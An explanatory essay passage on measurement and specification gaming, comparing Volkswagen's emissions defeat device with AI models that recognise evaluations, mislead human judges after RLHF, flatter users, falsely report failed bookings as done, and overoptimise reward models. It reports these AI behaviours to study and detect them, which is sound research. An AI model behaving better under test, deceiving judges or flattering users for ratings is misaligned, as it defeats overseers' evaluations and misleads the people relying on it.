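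Everitt and colleagues don't explain how the bug in their example works. Perhaps every receiver of this model gives the wrong position in a certain car park, and the car drove there. The relation between position and reading is then the same as before, so by their definition the car has not tampered. Or perhaps a certain series of turns puts the receiver in a faulty state, and its reading stays wrong afterwards. Then the car did change the relation, even though it never touched the hardware. A second receiver of the same model, switched on where the car stopped, would show which explanation is right. If it also shows the destination, the fault is in the receiver's design and its maker has to fix it. If it shows the true position, the car's driving caused the fault in the first receiver, and the car's designer has to prevent such driving or reset the receiver before each reading.

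Physical separation doesn't always determine where a measuring instrument ends. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant whose user rates it in an on-screen survey. The assistant enlarges the text, which is a normal service, but this makes some of the survey questions easier to overlook. The screen is part of both the assistant's work and the instrument that measures it.

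## Diesel cars that passed emissions tests and polluted on the road

In an emissions laboratory, it is easier to distinguish the measuring instrument from what it measures. The instrument consists of the laboratory's rollers, sampling pipes and gas analysers, and does not include the manufacturer's car. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. Volkswagen had not tampered with the laboratory's equipment. The company later pleaded guilty. According to the statement of facts that the US Department of Justice attached to the plea agreement, about 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche vehicles sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015 had such software.

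### What the laboratory measured

The test measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases in diesel exhaust that harm the lungs and help form smog. The car was placed on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver followed a prescribed sequence of speeds, called a drive cycle, while analysers measured the exhaust. The result was the mass of NOx emitted per kilometre, and the American limit for these cars was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

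The measurand is therefore the NOx that the car emits per kilometre of that cycle, on those rollers, while the purpose of the test is cleaner air. As with Rockwell hardness, the number means little without the procedure. Köhl (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, explains that regulators fixed the procedure tightly to make results reproducible and comparable, so that two laboratories would get the same figure for the same car. But a test that never varies is easy to recognise. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls identifying the European test "a trivial software engineering task", because the European Union had only one test cycle at the time.

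The American test cycles were published, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software that compared the car's movement with them. If the two matched, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno" mode, which met the NOx limit. Otherwise it ran in a "street" mode with much weaker emissions controls.

The engineers didn't leave the full emissions controls on because doing so had drawbacks. The larger 3.0-litre engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue. Injecting less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and fewer trips to the garage. In the 2.0-litre cars, dyno mode put extra stress on the exhaust system.

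Around 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that the software was classifying ordinary driving as a test and keeping the cars in dyno mode for too long, which put stress on the parts. They changed the cars to start in street mode and added the steering wheel angle as a second signal, because nobody steers on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed this update in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

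### What portable instruments found on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had meanwhile paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary traffic. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put a portable gas analyser in each of three cars and drove them over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, labelled A, B and C in the report. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test cycle in its laboratory.

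| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B, Passat | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C, BMW X5 | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The plea agreement attributes a figure of about 40 times the limit to this study, but the study's highest figure is 35 times. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* also gives "up to 40 times" as the figure for normal driving in general.

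An error in the portable analyser is unlikely to explain the gap between the road and laboratory results, because it would have to be enormous. On the road, the Jetta emitted at least 29 times as much NOx as in the laboratory, and the Passat at least 13 times as much. The same kind of analyser also gave low readings for the BMW on most routes, and sometimes for the Passat. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged 6 times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. Cold engines emit more NOx, but they don't explain the gap either, because Thompson and colleagues started their road tests with the engines warm.

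Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars, so they did not generalise about diesel vehicles. Their finding about the Volkswagens did not depend on a larger sample, because each car's emissions on the road could be compared with its own emissions in the laboratory.

### The four checks on a Volkswagen

The first check is to measure again with an untouched copy of the instrument. CARB's laboratory did roughly this, and the cars passed. The second check, recalibrating from a higher standard, would have changed nothing because nobody had corrupted the reference gases that calibrate the analysers. For the third check, Thompson and colleagues ran their portable analyser beside the laboratory's equipment while the Passat was on the rollers. This shows whether the two instruments agree, but an accurate analyser of any design would measure clean exhaust there because the exhaust is clean during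 the test. The cars failed only the last check, which measured their emissions in the kind of driving that the limit was supposed to control.

Volkswagen gamed the measured quantity, by the convention used for the sorting function. Its software recognised the emissions test much as the special-cased function recognised its ten lists.

This also explains why more inspection of the same kind helped so little. ICCT (2015) found American oversight much stricter than European oversight. US regulators retested about 15 per cent of vehicles themselves and published the results, while European authorities did no such confirmatory testing when they approved a model. Volkswagen's cars still got through the American system for years. Repeating the published test cycle on another car of the same model doesn't reveal the fault, because cars with the fault pass that cycle.

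An evaluator doesn't always have to test a car on the road. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) starts from a contract: if two test drives differ by no more than a set amount, their emissions may differ by no more than a second set amount. The experimenters drove a car through two altered versions of the European cycle, each within 15 km/h of the original speeds. One version changed the NOx by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. The other raised it by 404 milligrams per kilometre, to about 3.24 times the original figure, which broke the contract. Slightly varying the test cycle is an easy way to catch software that recognises it, but an evaluator who had tried only the first version would have passed the car.

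Road tests revealed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen learned of the study's results around March 2014, and for more than a year its employees gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that didn't address the real issue. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee, against instructions from superiors, told CARB that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. The company admitted to the software two weeks later. A large gap between the measurand and the purpose can have an innocent cause, as it did for the honest sorting function with three easy tests, and regulators couldn't rule that out here without a confession.

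### A rule about how the car works

In addition to the emissions test, American law required manufacturers to list and justify every part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and adjusts the emission controls in response. If such a part weakens the controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet, it is a "defeat device" and the EPA will not certify the car. There are exceptions for conditions that the official test already covers, for protecting the vehicle from damage and for starting the engine. The European definition is nearly identical, as *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) points out.

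The specification therefore had two parts, a limit on NOx over the test cycle and a ban on designs that make the cycle unrepresentative. Volkswagen met the limit but broke the ban, and hid the device by leaving it off the list. This still counts as gaming the measurand, even though the company plainly violated the written rules, because the ban applied to the car's design and the quantity being measured was still grams of NOx per kilometre. The reading was correct, and Volkswagen's fraud was in what it told regulators about the car.

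### False signals in a truck's own sensors

Some truck owners instead tamper with the truck's own measuring system. In a modern diesel truck, sensors in the exhaust send readings to a computer, which checks that the urea injection is working. If the urea tank runs dry, the computer warns the driver and eventually limits the engine's power. An emulator, a small box wired into the truck's electronics, sends the computer the signals of a working system. The owner saves the cost of urea and repairs, and the truck keeps its full power while emitting far more NOx.

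In this case, the diagnostic record shows the exhaust as clean when it is dirty, so this is tampering with the measuring system. The first of the four checks exposes it, because an inspector who puts an untouched sensor in the exhaust immediately gets a high reading.

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency searched 3,735 lorries in late 2017 and found emissions cheat devices on 293 of them, nearly 8 per cent. The agency searched at only a handful of sites, so this figure is not a national rate.

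US law uses the word "tampering" more broadly. The Clean Air Act forbids people to remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls, whether or not this makes any reading false. A mechanic who cuts out a soot filter but leaves the sensors alone has tampered in the legal sense, though the measuring system still works and will show a fault. Workshops often also reprogram the diagnostics to keep the warning light off, which is tampering in both senses. The EPA estimated in 2020 that people had removed or disabled the controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, about 15 per cent of those built with them. This estimate covers disabled controls and doesn't measure how many trucks had falsified sensors.

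### Seals for one fault, road tests for the other

Legal metrology, which governs instruments used in trade, has long dealt with owners who want their instruments to give wrong readings. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model of petrol pump, an authority examines a specimen, a step called type approval. Inspectors then test individual pumps and seal the adjusting parts, often with wire and lead. An owner can easily cut a seal but can't easily hide having done so. For pumps that run on software, the authority records the approved version so that an inspector can check whether the pump still runs it. The authority may also require a log of changes that the owner can't erase. A lock on an AI system's scoring code serves a similar purpose.

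None of these safeguards would have stopped Volkswagen. If the EPA had sealed the software in every new Jetta, the seal would have preserved the defeat device that the factory installed. Cars also go through type approval in Europe, but the approved object is the thing being measured rather than the measuring instrument, and approval depends on the same test that the software was written to detect.

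The reverse is only partly true. A road test of a new truck can't find an emulator that the owner installs two years later, but a roadside inspector with an independent analyser can, because the exhaust is as dirty as a defeat device would make it. Measuring vehicles in real use therefore works against both kinds of cheating, provided that it continues for as long as the vehicles are on the road. To tell which kind it was, the inspector has to compare the truck's own sensor readings with the independent ones. If they disagree, the fault is in the truck's measuring system, and if both are high even though the model passed its laboratory test, the fault is in the design.

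On 25 September 2015, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it was adding screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. The United States had banned both defeat devices and tampering well before the scandal. Many countries have replaced the old European test cycle with a newer one, the WLTC, according to *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, but software could be written to recognise the new cycle too. The larger change is the EU's Real Driving Emissions test, which takes place on public roads. Köhl and co-workers turned its rules into a program that checks recorded drives. Their results suggested that the car they tested had a defeat device, and Audi later confirmed that it did.

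The EU's Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, addresses both tampering and gaming. It keeps the road test and the ban on defeat devices, and it also requires manufacturers to protect emission controls and their data against tampering. It applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, which is too recent for any effect on the road to show.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also meet a test that differs from ordinary use, and researchers have borrowed the legal term for what may follow. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, defines a defeat device by three conditions. Some property of the input distinguishes the evaluation from deployment. The model's behaviour changes with that property, and neither the model nor its operators declare this. Finally, the change favours the test result:

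(average score in evaluation) − (average score in deployment) ≥ Δ > 0.

Ferrara distinguishes the score, which is the evaluation's stated criterion, from what the evaluation is intended to find out. This is close to the distinction between measurand and purpose. The definition excludes a model that says it is refusing a request because the request looks like a test, since the model has declared the switch.

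The closest match to Volkswagen resulted from people's decisions rather than a model's own habits. In April 2025 Meta submitted a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but the Llama-4 Maverick it released to the public was a different model. Ferrara's definition also covers models that learn during training to treat tests differently, without anyone having planned it.

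One such change may have appeared in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Some prompts began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

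The result comes from a single honeypot and a couple of days' work. peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling one in an earlier experiment, calls the findings "very tentative", and withdrew the post's first title, which had described the model as paranoid. Another possible explanation for the drop is that Fable 5.2 took the statement that a benchmark measures behaviour as an instruction, since it is a fairly broad hint to behave well.

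Instructions of that sort can have an effect of similar size. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 per cent with the harshest one, which listed forbidden tricks and threatened failure. For four models, such a prompt increased cheating in some cases. Testing two separate lines would help distinguish between the two explanations for Fable 5.2. One line would forbid shortcuts without mentioning a test, and the other would mention a test without hinting at what it measures.

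Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, came close to the second of these at OpenAI. They studied how six models respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised or lowered the rate substantially, depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This is stronger evidence than one honeypot, and it supports the view that models respond more to what the tester appears to want than to the fact of being tested.

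In their other result, the reverse of Volkswagen's, all six models did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. The gap was largest for the models whose output most often misidentified what the test was about. A regulator who relied on these tests would have thought the models less safe than they were. This isn't a defeat device by Ferrara's definition, because the models did worse in the tests, not better.

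So it isn't enough to know how often models recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, another of its models, during simulated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had also gone within months from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level.

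### How far the comparison with Volkswagen goes

The comparison with diesel cars holds best for diagnosing the problem. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the scorer correctly records good behaviour, and a second or recalibrated scorer will give the same result. To detect this, the evaluator has to vary the test or observe the model in real use. In one small example, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's honeypots, and peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem of cheating. But the model did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws.

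OpenAI now does something like both the laboratory and road tests used for cars. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations alongside monitoring in training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also makes the comparison with Volkswagen, and cites a NIST report which found that the industry's monitoring after release lags well behind its testing before release.

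Road testing is harder to apply to AI models than to cars. A portable analyser can measure the same pollutant, NOx, on a motorway and on the rollers, but somebody has to judge whether a model behaved well in a real conversation, and the judge may be another AI model with errors of its own. A model may also recognise that a simulated deployment is a test. Ferrara expects that models will eventually detect even the probes that check whether they have recognised a test.

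The biggest difference is that Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to deceive. Some of them objected to it in 2006, but a supervisor approved it and told them not to get caught. Investigators could therefore look for a particular function in the code and for the people who had ordered it, even though about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents. If a model became sensitive to tests during training, there may be no such function to find and nobody who knows about it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* makes this point, but it goes too far in treating every benchmark as a direct input to the model's reward. That is true only of tests that developers use in training or that closely resemble those tests.

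Ferrara's definition leaves out intent, so it can be used for both cases, but this also removes much of what made the ban on defeat devices enforceable. The ban relies on a list that the manufacturer signs. An AI developer could honestly sign a similar list of every condition under which its model changes its behaviour and still omit the one that matters, because nobody at the company has discovered it.

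## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball

For many tasks nobody can write a formula for success, so AI developers ask people to judge the results. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots this way. One, a hand whose task was to grasp a ball, learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it.

### Training on a choice between two clips

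Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained their agents in a loop. The agent starts by moving at random. A program shows a person pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person chooses the better clip in each pair. The program then fits a neural network, the reward predictor, to all the choices so far, so that the preferred clips get more predicted reward. The agent learns to earn more predicted reward, and the program takes new clips of its changed behaviour. People needed three to five seconds for a typical choice and saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

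People have to keep making these choices throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth forever. A person who sees such a rally during training can choose against it, which improves the predictor. But new choices can't correct the predictor's mistake if the person makes the same one.

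The hand exploited a mistake of that kind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how it placed itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The predictor allows for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answered at random. Random errors average out over hundreds of choices, but the lack of depth in the video misleads most judges in the same direction, so more choices from the same camera would only have made the predictor more confident.

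### An intact camera and an intact judge

The measurand is whether the hand grasps the ball. The measuring system consists of the simulated camera, the clip, the person judging it and the predictor, and the reading is the predicted reward. The camera showed the scene correctly from its position, and neither the judge's eyesight nor the judge's idea of a grasp changed. A second judge watching the same clip would probably have made the same mistake, but a second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball. By the four checks, this is exploiting instrument error.

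The gridworld agent that held a picture in front of its camera complicates this, because it also blocked the view and that counted as tampering. The cases differ because the camera is there to film the hand, whose position is the work the agent submits, while the picture is a foreign object that hides the work. The distinction is fairly thin, and it would be thinner if the hand had covered the lens.

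OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth, rather than adding a second camera. This fixed the measuring instrument without changing the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists the hand as an example. That label would fit the convention used here if the judges had been told to choose the clip that *looks* more like a grasp.

### Answers that became more convincing

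Developers train language models in much the same way, except that people compare answers instead of clips. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes models better at their tasks or only better at persuading the judges. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and another wrote short programs. Both tasks have a trusted standard. Judges without a time limit had settled the right answers to the questions, and each program had to pass about 34 tests on average.

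Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to judge the answers, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. After RLHF, the models were correct about as often as before, but people approved of their work more often. The last two columns show the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
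| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions; a model of human verdicts on such answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; a model of general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few tests the judges wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the judges' mistakes, because they earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs.

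The experiment has a serious flaw, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the story. The answering model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000, and in 86 to 88 per cent of cases this wasn't enough to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50.

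Wen's team considers the missing information part of the design, since real judges also lack information. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human judges, so the figures in the table still hold for the models Wen's team trained, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. A model that can't find out the right answer can only raise its score by arguing better. Once the story was included, being right raised the score. The programming result is less affected, because the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions.

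### When the user is the judge

A developer can also use a model's own users as judges and train it on their ratings, which are free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small open model, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users described an urge, such as to take drugs, and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. In a third, users were unsure about a harmful step, such as trying smoking, and gave better ratings if they took it and had a good time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the step.

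The model still learned to give harmful encouragement when only 2 per cent of the users in the drug-taking conversations rewarded it. It recognised those users from hints about their character and gave everybody else proper advice. Standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues had no real users in their experiments, and they call the setting with the undecided users unrealistic.

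A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's automated tests looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

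Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later measured how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Compared with the other group, those who used the sycophantic model were about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, on a seven-point scale. They also rated the model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more.

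In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and said things such as "it wasn't me". An AI classifier sorted the conversations and made some mistakes, and users who rate conversations may not be typical.

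### An instrument that learns

A human judge does several jobs that a laboratory keeps separate. The judge is the sensor, who looks at the clip or reads the answer, and is often also the source of the standard, because what counts as a good holiday plan depends on what the judge wants. There is a higher authority than the judge on whether a program works, but not on which holiday the judge prefers.

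The person also changes with use. A kitchen scale returns to zero after each weighing, but a person remembers an answer, and a good answer is supposed to change what they believe. If every such change counted as altering the instrument, teaching somebody geometry would be tampering. Krakovna and colleagues encounter this problem with an imagined system that directs traffic, which can satisfy drivers by giving useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They see no clear distinction between the two.

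The test for the buggy GPS receiver partly applies to people. After the conversation ends, one can ask the person to judge new work from another source. If they judge it as they would have before the conversation, they only misread one item, but if they now apply a different standard to everything, the agent has altered the instrument or its calibration.

### Misleading, flattering and changing the judge

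An agent that misleads a judge about a fact is exploiting instrument error. The robot hand did this, and so did the model that reported a booking it hadn't made. The judge still wants a real grasp or a real ticket, and would reverse the verdict after learning the truth. The agent is tampering if it alters something the judge relies on to check, such as the booking record.

Flattery can belong to either kind of proxy exploitation, depending on what the developer set out to measure. If the measurand is how much users like the answers, the thumbs-up for GPT-4o were correct readings, because users did like them, and the update gamed the measurand. If the developer asks for a rating of quality and flattery raises it, then flattery is an influence quantity, like heat in the sensor of a scale, and the model has exploited instrument error. Cheng and colleagues collected quality ratings that flattery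 had raised in this way.

Meta's chatbot shows how easily one becomes the other. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it partly to earn heart reactions, which users often leave at the end of a pleasant conversation. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests. With too much of this training, a model began to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The count of hearts is accurate, but Han and colleagues meant it to stand in for user satisfaction, which it overstates.

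Changing what the judge wants is tampering with the calibration, because the judge's wants are the standard for the ratings. Influencing the user's feedback was tampering in the gridworlds for a similar reason. If an undecided user takes up smoking on a model's advice and enjoys it, they give an honest high rating by their new standard. This is the same trick as the miller's with the check weights, and discovering it requires a record of what the user wanted before the advice.

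This can't be the whole definition, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues compare a person's judgements and actions with that person's lasting values rather than passing preferences. That seems the right comparison, but it requires a judgement about the person that can't come from metrology. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment are a borderline case. They may have formed a false belief about their quarrel, or they may have lowered the standard for their own conduct. Asking them to judge a similar quarrel between strangers would help show which happened.

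### Remedies for a human judge

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) counts the hand among the early examples of reward hacking and concludes that there is still no solution that will hold up as models rapidly become more capable. The partial remedies for human judges address different problems.

| Remedy | Misleading about a fact | Flattery | Changed wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
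| More viewpoints | Works unless one trick covers them all | Works only if they are other people's | Doesn't help |
| Aided judgement | Helps, but can lead to subtler tricks | Helps if the judge wants to know | The aid may influence the judge too |
| Delayed feedback | Works if the truth comes out | Uncertain | Can make it worse |
| Judges the agent never meets | Doesn't help much | Works against personal flattery | Protects the standard, but it is somebody else's |

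A second viewpoint helps most when it can reveal a fact. Having the full story helped Chandna and colleagues' reward model roughly as a side camera would have helped in judging the hand. A flattered user already sees the compliment and likes it, so the second view has to come from someone else. Cheng and colleagues got that view from a Reddit forum, using 2,000 posts in which readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

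Better tools, more time and AI assistants that look for errors can help people judge a model's work. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model being trained from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). This trick is harder for a person or another model to recognise.

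Delayed feedback catches the lie about the booking because the traveller finds out at the airport. It may also catch some flattery, as the regretted messages suggest. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, and Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. If long-term satisfaction is measured by whether people come back, rewarding it may also reward flattery.

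Delaying feedback is probably the wrong approach when an agent can change what a person wants. The delay gives the agent a reason to influence the person before they give the rating, and their rating then reflects the changed wants. MONA rewards only the next step to avoid this. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. A developer who delays feedback to catch lies may therefore be encouraging manipulation that is worse than the lies.

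Judges who never meet the agent are the nearest thing to an untouched copy. Williams and colleagues point out that the model knows nothing about these judges, so it can only use tricks that work on people in general. Those tricks can be enough, since the model in Wen and colleagues' study fooled judges who were strangers to it. Strangers also don't know what a particular user wants, and Han and colleagues turned to users' reactions because paid annotators may have different priorities. A program that has learned from such judgements doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested one whose training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

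## Reward models, their errors and the data that calibrate them

Human judges are too slow to score every answer that a language model writes in training, so developers train another model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. It scores written answers the way the robot hand's reward predictor scored clips. The reward model reproduces the judges' errors and adds some of its own. The added errors are easier to study because experimenters can check the model against the judges.

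### An instrument calibrated on pairs of answers

The labels that calibrate a reward model record which of two answers people preferred. If the model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that a labeller will prefer either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded labels. The score is meant to measure how much the labellers would like an answer if they followed the developer's guidelines.

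The maker of a kitchen scale knows how its sensor bends under a load, so its readings can be trusted between two known weights. There is no comparable physical law for a reward model. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) imagines two thermometers that each learned their scale from data. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, but they disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature, so at least one of them is not reliably measuring temperature. Žliobaitė argues that standard machine learning tests can't rule this out.

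Suppose a reward model is trained on labelled pairs in which the longer answer was usually also the more informative one. A model that learned to reward length and one that learned to reward information would rank nearly every test pair the same way. Their rankings would differ on long, empty answers, which were rare in the labelled data. Training against the model that rewards length finds such answers because it searches for whatever scores highest.

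### Gold scores and proxy scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this search can go before it does harm. Doing so with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a large reward model instead, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller proxy models on 90 per cent of these labels. They then selected or trained for a high proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

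They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward and the language model itself changes. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had drifted from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

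best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and the number of labels it was trained on. The starting model scores 0 by definition. The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

This example uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gao and colleagues found no exact formula for the proxy score, but it grew roughly in proportion to d, so the example sets the score to 1.2d.

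| Answers to choose from | Drift d | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

A developer who sees only the proxy column would keep going. One of the paper's real examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are noisy, and at 30,000 answers the gold score for this one had recovered.)

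Random noise and unfamiliar answers both make the proxy differ from the gold score. If the only error were independent random noise that varied as much as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops holding.

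They also found that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one against the same proxy, though they compared only two sizes. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

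All of the overoptimisation here exploits instrument error, because the gold score is both the measurand and the experiment's only purpose, so no gap between the two could appear. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the set-up leaves out the further error that arises when people prefer what only looks right, and they give the robot hand as an example. They also thought that their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the formulas might fail for models that could, and models have become far more capable since 2022.

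### What later work confirmed and revised

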